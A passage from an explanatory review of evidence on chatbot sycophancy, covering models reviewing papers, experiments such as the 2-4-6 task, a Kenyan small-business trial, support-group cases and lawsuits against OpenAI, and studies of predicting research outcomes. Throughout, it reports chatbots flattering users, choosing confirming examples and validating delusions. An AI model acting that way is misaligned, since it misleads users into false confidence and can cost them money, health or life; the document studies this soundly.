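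Models can also be too harsh, so a low score from a model does not prove that a paper is bad. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that models tended to be stricter than people when writing the summaries that recommend whether to accept a paper. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes papers that model reviewers repeatedly scored low, although human reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and ICLR had accepted one.

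The comments in a model's review may be more useful than its score. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 commented on full papers. Between 31% and 39% of its points matched those of a human reviewer, about as often as two human reviewers match each other. An author can also check a criticism against the paper, but can't check a score that way.

### Business ideas and the newest models

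Models give much more undeserved praise on some subjects than on others. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics exam questions and 0.3% on chemistry. The rates on moral reasoning were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of this praise was for the user's answer or conclusion, such as calling it more nuanced than most people would manage, rather than for the user's intelligence or effort. Users may find praise for an answer harder to recognise as flattery because it reads like an assessment.

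A business plan partly resembles both kinds of question. The cost of the van is arithmetic, like an exam question, and a model may well correct a mistake in it. Whether office managers will care about plants is unknown when the owner asks, so the high rates for moral reasoning may be the better guide to that part, though this is a guess.

The evidence on business ideas is mostly anecdotal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One startup founder wrote that he deliberately gave ChatGPT weak business logic and it supported every suggestion. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so their collection overrepresents people who had noticed it. Users' memories are also unreliable. Another user said that GPT-4o was objective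 in April and became too agreeable after May, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

Independent research also lags behind new releases. None of the studies above covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers describe their own tests of major new models in documents called system cards, but the company that sells the model chooses the tests. The GPT-4o update had looked good in OpenAI's own tests.

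None of these studies measured how often chatbots praise ideas whose real outcome is known. The reviews of scientific papers come closest, but they were compared with the opinions of other experts rather than with what happened when someone tried the idea. To measure this, researchers could collect old business plans that succeeded or failed, remove any that the model might recognise, and present each one as its owner would have. They could then count how many successes and how many failures the model praised.

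## Does a chatbot's agreement make people surer of wrong ideas?

To test whether a chatbot's agreement makes people surer of wrong ideas, researchers need ideas they know are wrong. Business plans are poorly suited to this because nobody knows during the experiment which ones will fail. So in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a number puzzle whose answer they knew but the participants did not.

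### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the puzzle in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule, and they tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. People who suspected "even numbers rising by 2" mostly proposed triples like 8-10-12. Because these fit, people grew surer of their guess, but the actual rule was "increasing numbers". Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not their guess.

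Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot supply the triples. Their 557 participants, recruited online, all started with 2-4-6, wrote down a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat then showed them another triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The median participant finished the study in 5.4 minutes. The researchers gave the model different instructions for each of five groups:

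| Group | What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Showed even numbers that broke the person's guessed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% | at most +9.5 |
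| Confirming | Showed even numbers that fit the person's guessed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | Ran the game, with no instructions about praise or triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did worst. About 6% of them found the rule, a fifth of the rate among people who saw random even numbers. Yet the chatbot group ended the game slightly surer of their guess than when they started. The difference between these two groups' success rates is far too large to explain by chance, although the researchers had not listed this comparison among their predictions.

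People were expected to find the rule less often with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. They did (8.4% versus 14.1%), but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.143, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven). Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because they did not rule out enough. A triple such as 2-8-14 refutes "rising by 2" but still goes up in equal steps, so a person could move from one narrow rule to another. Answers were also marked strictly, so "even numbers that go up" counted as wrong.

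The results on confidence are much firmer. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw confirming examples from the chatbot became 10.5 points surer of their wrong answers on average, while those who saw disconfirming examples became 15.8 points less sure.

Uneven drop-out somewhat weakens the comparison with random numbers. In the random-number group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because they were annoyed that a computer had refuted their guess twice. Those who stayed may have been more persistent. But if the same share had also left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

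### Why a perfect reasoner goes wrong too

Batista and Griffiths argue that even someone who reasons perfectly will be misled if she takes a chatbot's examples for independent evidence. In their view, this can happen without vanity or the habit Wason noticed of looking for examples that fit an idea.

To see this with numbers, suppose that the puzzle uses only numbers from 2 to 20 and that only two rules are possible. The narrow rule, "even numbers rising by 2", is false and allows 8 triples, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The true rule, "any even numbers", allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If a source picks at random from the triples that the rule allows, it will show 8-10-12 one time in 8 under the narrow rule and one time in 1,000 under the broad one. The likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule is therefore

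(1/8) ÷ (1/1,000) = 125

Someone who gives the narrow rule a 1% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 99 in its favor. One confirming triple raises those odds to 125 to 99, and a second raises them to 15,625 to 99.

| Confirming triples seen | Her belief in the false rule, if she thinks they are random | What she should believe, if the chatbot picks them to fit her guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
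| 1 | 56% | 1% |
| 2 | over 99% | 1% |

Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses the triples. A chatbot that picks triples to fit the rule she has just stated will show her one like 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the real likelihood ratio is 1. If it had picked at random from all the even triples, the first one would have had a 99.2% chance of breaking her rule.

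Batista and Griffiths also prove that people who use such a chatbot make no progress as a group. In their model, each person states a rule at random, with a probability proportional to how strongly she believes it. Suppose 1,000 people each give the narrow rule a 1% chance. About 10 of them state it, and the chatbot gives them a triple that fits it. The other 990 state the broad rule, and about 8 of them get a triple that also fits the narrow rule. Those 18 people now give the narrow rule a 56% chance, while the other 982 know it is false. The average belief across all 1,000 is still 1%, but 18 people have become much more confident in a false rule.

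Confirming examples raised real participants' confidence by 9.5 points, far less than the jump from 1% to 56%. One reason is that participants were fairly sure to begin with. The group that saw random numbers lost 57 points on average, so it must have started at an average of at least 57 out of 100, and the other groups probably started near the same level. The argument explains why confidence rose in one group and collapsed in another, but it doesn't predict how much a chatbot will change a real person's confidence.

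### Users who suspect flattery

The perfect reasoner in that example trusts the chatbot completely. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who also reason by Bayes' rule, and tested the effects of occasional flattery and of users being wary of it. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, trusting users became at least 99% sure of the false answer more often than with an impartial chatbot.

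The sycophantic chatbot in this simulation also invents evidence, so its falsehoods, rather than its agreement, might have caused the harm. To test this, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some trusting users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every level. Random errors can support or contradict the user's opinion, while a sycophantic chatbot's errors all support what the user just said, which makes the user more likely to say it again.

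A user who had been warned about sycophancy was most at risk from a chatbot that flattered her only some of the time, because she still trusted it enough to be misled. She estimated from the replies how much the chatbot was flattering her, and once 60% or more of them were sycophantic, she noticed quickly and stopped relying on them, so false certainty became rarer again. She was also more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The confirming triples in the 2-4-6 task were also selected true facts, since every one of them fit the rule.

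Suspicion may protect real users less. Chandra and colleagues point out that Allan Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept believing in his theory.

### Facts and compliments

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether people with real opinions behave like the reasoners in these models. It reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and rated both again. Some talked to a version instructed to validate their view, some to a version that challenged it, and some to the model without special instructions. A control group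 talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

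In the third experiment, the most relevant to praise for ideas, Rathje and colleagues tested versions of the validating and challenging chatbots with and without facts. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme views than the challenging one, but only when both offered facts. Compliments made the conversation more enjoyable, but one-sided facts changed opinions. This fits Du and colleagues' suggestion that a bare "great idea" has little effect, and Batista and Griffiths's account, in which the harm comes from the choice of examples.

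The participants judged the validating chatbots to be unbiased and the challenging ones to be highly biased, like the trusting user in the simulations. But a political attitude has no correct answer, so someone who grows surer of his view on gun control has not necessarily made a mistake. As of January 2026, the work was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

### An experiment in which a flattering chatbot helped

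The best evidence against the worry is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and a share fund, estimating someone's tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to give a stranger. Most of the tasks paid real money. Each person read the task, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first discussed it with a chatbot for about three minutes.

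The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured the person's initial leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument supported that leaning. Its sycophancy was about average compared with 54 other models given the same opening messages.

Yet people who talked to the chatbot ended up further from their first leaning than people who decided alone. The gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much choices normally vary. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

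Their explanation is that the chatbot both flattered and informed people, and the information outweighed the flattery. The amount of flattery still mattered. A version told to make people feel confident in their leaning was 59 points more likely to mention an argument when it supported them, and it moved them away from their first leaning less than the ordinary version did. But even this version did not leave people more entrenched than those who had no chatbot.

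Confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations on the tasks with correct answers. Some of that increase was justified, because accuracy had improved. An average cannot show whether people who were still wrong after the conversation had also become surer, which Batista and Griffiths measured.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compare chatbots with different things. Batista and Griffiths, like Cheng and colleagues, had no group that worked without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann did, so theirs is the better test of whether someone is better off not discussing a plan with a chatbot. In all of these experiments, the more agreeable of two chatbots tended to leave people surer of themselves or closer to their initial views. The evidence so far leans towards an ordinary chatbot being no worse than none, at least for short conversations about standard problems.

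### From a number game to a business plan

The two main experiments also differed in what the chatbot could offer. In one, it could explain the method for working out a tax bill to someone who had never seen it, while in the 2-4-6 task it could only choose which numbers to show.

A chatbot that flatters the man with the plants but also lists the costs of running a van could therefore leave him better off than he was without it. But if he asks for evidence that offices will pay, the chatbot can only choose which stories to tell him, and it may pick plant-rental firms that did well. Even if the stories are true, he would have heard the same ones if his plan were hopeless, so they are almost no evidence that it will work (their likelihood ratio is close to 1).

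The comparison has limits, because choosing an example is different from giving a verdict. A reader can see that "your plan is excellent" is an opinion, but 8-10-12 looks like data. The wrong answers in the puzzle were also mild. "Even numbers rising by 2" is too narrow, but every triple it predicts does fit the rule, whereas the predictions behind a faster-than-light drive would fail.

Participants also had little at stake in the puzzle, since they earned $1.10 and lost no money for a wrong guess. Higher stakes could make people either less or more easily swayed by a chatbot. A man about to spend his savings has more reason to check the chatbot's examples against other sources, and he can ring an office manager, which no participant could do. But he may also have wanted the business for years. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that strongly held beliefs may be harder to shift than a guess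 about numbers, or that the effect on them may be larger.

The experiments also differ from Brooks's case in how long people spent with an idea. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had decided which way they leaned only moments before the chatbot replied, and the conversation ended within four minutes. Brooks talked to ChatGPT about one idea for most of three weeks. The simulations suggest that small pushes in one direction add up over a long conversation, but these experiments lasted only minutes, too short a time to show whether that happens in people.

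## Do people fail because of chatbot advice, or would they have failed anyway?

About two in three new American businesses close within ten years, and this was so before anyone could ask a chatbot for advice. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) cites 2024 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics showing that 79.6% of businesses survive one year, 50.6% survive five and 34.7% survive ten. The one-year rate was the same for establishments that opened in March 1994, when 453,134 of 569,419 were still open a year later (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, 2018). Not every closure is a failure, because some owners close a healthy business to retire or move. Nobody keeps such figures for amateur theories of physics, but the share that turn out to be right is surely far smaller than the share of businesses that survive.

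If the man with the plants goes out of business after eight months, he might have failed without the chatbot's praise, since about 20% of new businesses close in their first year anyway. Suppose chatbot praise raised first-year closures from 204 to 250 in 1,000 and saved no business that would otherwise have closed. Then 46 of the 250 owners would have failed because of the praise, but nobody could tell from the accounts which 46. For any one of the 250, the chance that praise made the difference would be about 18%.

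Praise can also cause business failures without changing the failure rate. If it persuades 1,000 more people to open a business, and they do as well as everyone else, about 204 of those businesses will close within a year. The survival rate stays at 79.6%, even though none of those closures would have happened without the praise. National statistics therefore cannot show whether praise causes failures, but a trial that gives a chatbot to randomly chosen business owners can help.

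### A trial with 640 Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a trial of this kind from May to November 2023, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Most sold food, clothes or farm produce, or ran computer shops. Monthly profits before the trial averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120).

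The researchers gave 322 of the owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to act as an expert mentor for Kenyan owners with little money, find out about the business, and then offer three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number for more detail. The researchers also warned them that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think about which parts to use. The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly any of them seem to have used the guides, so this group shows roughly what happens without advice.

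Over the next two months, four surveys measured revenue and profits. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimate in the 2024 paper was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

The average combined two opposite results. Before they looked for effects, the researchers had planned to compare owners whose businesses were doing better than the median with those doing worse. In the latest version, which *Management Science* has accepted as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. (The loss was about 8% in the 2024 paper.) The evidence for the loss is stronger, with p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain after correcting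 for the number of comparisons.

The same assistant helped stronger owners and hurt weaker ones, and the two groups differed in which advice they acted on. Strong owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Weak owners more often picked general advice, such as advertising or cutting prices, which lowers revenue if it brings in no new customers. The weaker owners did not ask worse questions. A program that tried to tell the two groups apart by their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The assistant also gave both groups similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average.

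This explanation is less secure than the results, because the researchers looked for it afterwards. A figure in the appendix also complicates it. Without the assistant, 41% of weak owners and 55% of strong owners mentioned discounts or advertising. Access to the assistant raised the share among weak owners by about 12 points. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, so the harm must have depended on who used them and how, or come from something else.

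### Why the trial does not isolate praise

The assistant did flatter its users. The appendix reproduces a conversation with a milk seller who was losing customers after a price rise. When he typed "5" to hear more about flexible pricing, it replied "Great choice". When he typed "5" again for other dairy products, it replied "Excellent choice". He later reported that customers didn't like the new products and that yogurt hadn't worked, then chose milk-based snacks and got another "Great choice!". The assistant praised whatever he chose, so its praise was no guide to which option would sell. It had also sensibly advised him to try a small quantity first.

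Everyone who used the assistant could get both compliments and suggestions, and the group without it got neither, so the trial measures their combined effect. It also differs from the plant man's situation because the discounts were often the assistant's suggestion rather than the owner's own idea. Bad advice can cost an owner money even without flattery.

The owners had also already started their businesses, so the trial can't show whether praise leads people to open one they otherwise wouldn't have, though about a fifth of the questions were about opportunities and new business ideas. Two months is too short to say much about survival, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models. It is also unclear how familiar the owners were with chatbots. The researchers write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that 80% had never used one, but a table in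 their appendix shows 36% using ChatGPT at least once a week.

Other experiments have found clearer gains. Otis and colleagues compare their trial with studies of narrower work, such as writing advertisements or answering customers, where AI improved performance by up to about 0.40 standard deviations and the weakest workers gained most. A worker can often use a drafted email unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which of two dozen suggestions suits the business. A more recent field experiment with several hundred fast-growing startups found higher revenue among firms that learned how others had built AI into their work, but those firms weren't asking a chatbot whether their plans were good.

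Two more trials of AI advisers are registered but have not yet reported results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) runs until 15 November 2026 and measures outcomes including sales and profits. The World Bank's trial, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026), was registered in May.

To isolate the effect of praise, researchers would need at least three groups of people with their own plans. One would get a chatbot's comments with praise, another would get the same comments without it, and the third would not use a chatbot. The researchers would then record who went ahead, how much they spent and what they earned. Neither the Kenyan trial nor the experiment with startups did this.

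### Cases from people who came forward

The Human Line Project, the support group where Allan Brooks now works, collects stories of people whom chatbots have harmed. By March 2026 it had stories from 22 countries, involving more than $1 million spent on delusional projects, according to press reports. By early May it had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries, according to MyJoyOnline's *Musk's AI told me people were coming to kill me*, a repost of a BBC report. The BBC spoke to 14 people in six countries who had used various chatbots. In each case the chatbot drew the user into a shared mission, such as setting up a company or telling the world about a scientific breakthrough.

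People choose whether to join this collection. It began, according to VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI*, when Etienne Brisson, whose relative had gone to hospital with delusions, asked on Reddit for similar experiences. Publicity brings in more people. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives* (2026) describes a man called James, who spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and was still trying when he read about Brooks in The New York Times and recognised himself. The rise from 22 countries to 31 could therefore reflect more harm, more news coverage or both.

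Such a collection can show that these episodes happen, that they are not confined to one chatbot or country, and what they tend to have in common, but not how often they happen. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 414 cases is less than one per million users. That ratio doesn't measure a user's risk, because many people who had such an experience have never heard of the project, are too ashamed to write to it, or still believe in their discovery. If only one in a thousand wrote in, the true number would be 414,000. Some of those who did write would have become ill even without a chatbot.

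A useful rate would be based on the number of people who showed a chatbot a flawed idea and were told it was good, but nobody has counted them. The total number of users is a poor substitute because most of them want help with an email or a recipe. The $1 million is also hard to interpret because illness may explain some of the spending.

In a press release about a client's suit against OpenAI, the law firm Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026) also cites a large total, from data suggesting that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania or psychosis every week. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them would be manic or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist. The total matters for deciding how ChatGPT should respond to users who may be ill, but it doesn't measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT.

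### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In court, plaintiffs have to say what would have happened without the chatbot. One federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate's lawyers claim that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. But they also describe the delusional world as one he was "more than ready to believe". OpenAI can use that phrase to argue that he might have believed it anyway.

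Michael Lines, who already had bipolar disorder, makes a more modest claim in a lawsuit filed in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT turned a manic episode into weeks of delusion and pushed him to attempt suicide, as Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports. His lawyers don't have to prove that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT, but they do have to separate the harm it added from what his illness would have caused anyway.

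Civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A plaintiff relying only on statistics would have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk, since otherwise at least half of the people harmed would have been harmed anyway. In the example of the 1,000 businesses, closures would have to rise from 204 to more than 408. No study has measured such an effect from praise. A saved conversation can make up for the missing statistics if it shows someone giving up a plan and then returning to it when the chatbot encourages them.

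So far OpenAI has relied largely on arguments other than causation. It calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if the courts agree, product liability claims could fail because that law covers products. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that AI companies will also invoke free speech and Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Any of these three arguments could win a case without anyone deciding whether the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI has also said that it trains its models to direct people who talk of harming themselves towards help.

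The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco ordered twelve of them to be coordinated. Five of the eight cases in the original request are over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). In April a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit continue alongside a related one in the state court. These decisions are procedural and don't determine what ChatGPT caused. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media.

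Little of this concerns praise for ideas. The National Law Review says the twelve coordinated cases have nothing to do with bad business advice. Brooks's and Jacob Irwin's complaints come closest, but even a verdict for them would be little evidence of how chatbot praise affects a healthy person with a weak business plan.

### Bad plans that people dropped

When a chatbot talks people out of a bad plan, they lose nothing, so they have no reason to sue or contact a support group, and no journalist will look for them. Such cases rarely get recorded, but two did because of the circumstances around them. ChatGPT told the Reddit user with the jar lids not to quit his job, and Gemini's objection ended Brooks's belief in his theory. Gemini may not have been the only cause, because KIOS reports that Brooks had started to have doubts when nobody answered his warnings.

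Counting the failures that a chatbot prevents could change the total a great deal. At the invented rates used earlier, a chatbot would praise 850 of 1,000 flawed plans and criticise 150. If praise persuades 4% of the people who receive it to go ahead with plans they would otherwise have dropped, and criticism persuades 20% of the people who receive it to drop plans they would otherwise have pursued, the chatbot has caused 34 failures and prevented 30. A reporter could find up to 34 victims but would have no way to find the 30 people who avoided failure. Criticism will also stop some good plans, and those losses are just as hard to see.

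A randomised trial counts both kinds of effect, because it compares everyone who had the chatbot with everyone who did not. If the assistant in Kenya talked an owner out of a ruinous purchase, the data include his higher profits, even if he never mentioned the advice.

### Evidence for each link from praise to loss

| Link | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is flawed | Later checks by experts or programmers; theorems known to be false | Strong where someone checked, which is rare for business plans |
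| The model endorses it | Saved conversations; tests with thousands of prompts | Strong for personal conduct and false theorems, anecdotal for business plans |
| The user's confidence rises | Randomised experiments lasting minutes; Brooks's transcript | Fairly strong for agreeing versus disagreeing chatbots, mixed for a chatbot versus none |
| The user commits money or time | Interviews and court filings; Kenyan owners' reports of what they changed | Fairly strong that people act on a chatbot's advice, anecdotal for praise |
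| The world rejects the idea | Revenue and profits in Kenya; outcomes of a few individual cases | Moderate for weaker businesses taking general advice, anecdotal for users' own ideas |
| The user would not have committed without the endorsement | The Kenyan trial, for advice as a whole; opinions of the people involved, for praise | Moderate for advice, very weak for praise |

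## Can a model or an expert tell which scientific idea will work before it is tried?

Testing how well experts and models judge research ideas requires carrying out many of the ideas and comparing the results with what the judges said beforehand, which takes thousands of hours of skilled work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) was the first study to do this on a large scale with ideas written by a model.

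The 43 ideas came from an earlier study, and all proposed new ways of prompting language models. Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, wrote 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the other 24. The team randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers without telling them its source. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average programming the idea, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source, scored the finished projects. In the earlier study, a similar group of experts had scored the same ideas from written descriptions.

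| Average score (1–10) | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them. After people tried the ideas, the overall score of the model's ideas fell by about two points, three times as much as the score of the human ideas. The experts' predictions of how well the human ideas would work were right on average, but their predictions for the model's ideas were far too high.

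The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that experts overrated the model's ideas, but not that those ideas turned out worse than the human ones. The initial scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. Most correlated only weakly with the later scores, and the model's ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

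### Why reading an idea misled the experts

When the experts read an idea, they often scored it as if it would work. One reviewer wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that, if the experiments succeeded, the result would be a solid paper. After the experiments, reviewers could judge the results, and one marked down a method meant to make chatbots more empathetic because it did little better than prompting for empathy.

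A written idea also leaves out many of the details that decide whether it succeeds. Reviewers of the finished projects criticised missing comparisons with older methods, badly chosen measures and high computing requirements, problems that reviewers of the written ideas had hardly mentioned.

Some of the model's ideas called for experiments that were too expensive to run. One was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher testing it used automatic ratings instead, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. Researchers made the same switch for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the result, so they explain only a small part of the fall.

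In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared 26 research ideas that people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In ten of the 26 pairs, a judge reading only the text rated the untested version higher, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge was choosing by the quality of the writing.

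### Picking the better of two ideas

Asking which of two methods will do better on a given test is fairer than asking for a score out of ten, because the question has a right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Each of their 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended.

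According to the team, models without special training did no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well, even with a program that searched earlier papers for it. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs labeled with their winners. With the search program, this version was right 77% of the time.

Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, all on language topics they knew. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, and the trained system was right on 29. The best expert on each topic would have got 27, but the team could identify the best experts only after seeing the answers. With so few pairs, the system's lead over the panels is uncertain.

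The experts agreed with each other more than they agreed with the results. On average, 75% of their answers matched the majority of their own panel, but this is weak evidence of a shared understanding because five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. Mathematical complexity also often misled the experts when the more complex method failed.

The team also tested the system on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas. Researchers had already run the experiments for these ideas, which came from the same project as the 43 carried out for Si and colleagues. The system picked the winner in 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

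In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and compared it with GPT-5 without special training for the task.

| Judge | Pairs tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 1,585 from AI conferences | 51.9% |
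| GPT-4.1, trained, with paper search | 1,585 from AI conferences | 77.0% |
| Panels of five experts | 45 on language topics | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 on language topics | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained, with paper search | 45 on language topics | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1, trained, with paper search | 33 unpublished | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 869 from language leaderboards | 20–25% |
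| GPT-5, untrained | 869 from language leaderboards | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 869 from language leaderboards | 77.1% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 705 from other leaderboards | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 705 from other leaderboards | 45.7% |

The models were scored more strictly than the experts. Models often favor whichever idea they read first, so both teams asked each question twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as right only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed at random both times would score 25% rather than 50%, so GPT-5's 61.1% is well above guessing. GPT-4.1 may also have some ability that its 51.9% doesn't reflect, because its failures include pairs on which it changed its answer when the order changed.

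But GPT-5's training data may have included some of the results. Many of the language leaderboards cover older papers, while the 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, come from 2024 or later. On those pairs, GPT-5 and the trained model each gave a consistent right answer less than half the time. Training on one field carried over only partly to others.

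A model could also predict correctly but give worthless reasons. Mule and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-8B to explain their choices. One version often wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. That version was the most accurate on the pairs from other fields, at 49.1%.

A system that picks the winner in 77% of pairs, and the loser in at most 23%, gives a likelihood ratio of at least 3.3 in favor of the idea it picks. This helps a researcher choose which of two methods to try first. It is less useful to someone with a single theory, because the system only picks the better of two ideas, and both may be hopeless.

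### Predicting experiments in the natural sciences

Outside AI research, both models and experts have predicted results poorly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Each question described the set-up and measurements and asked for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a short explanation or a number. The team turned off web search so the models could not look up the answers.

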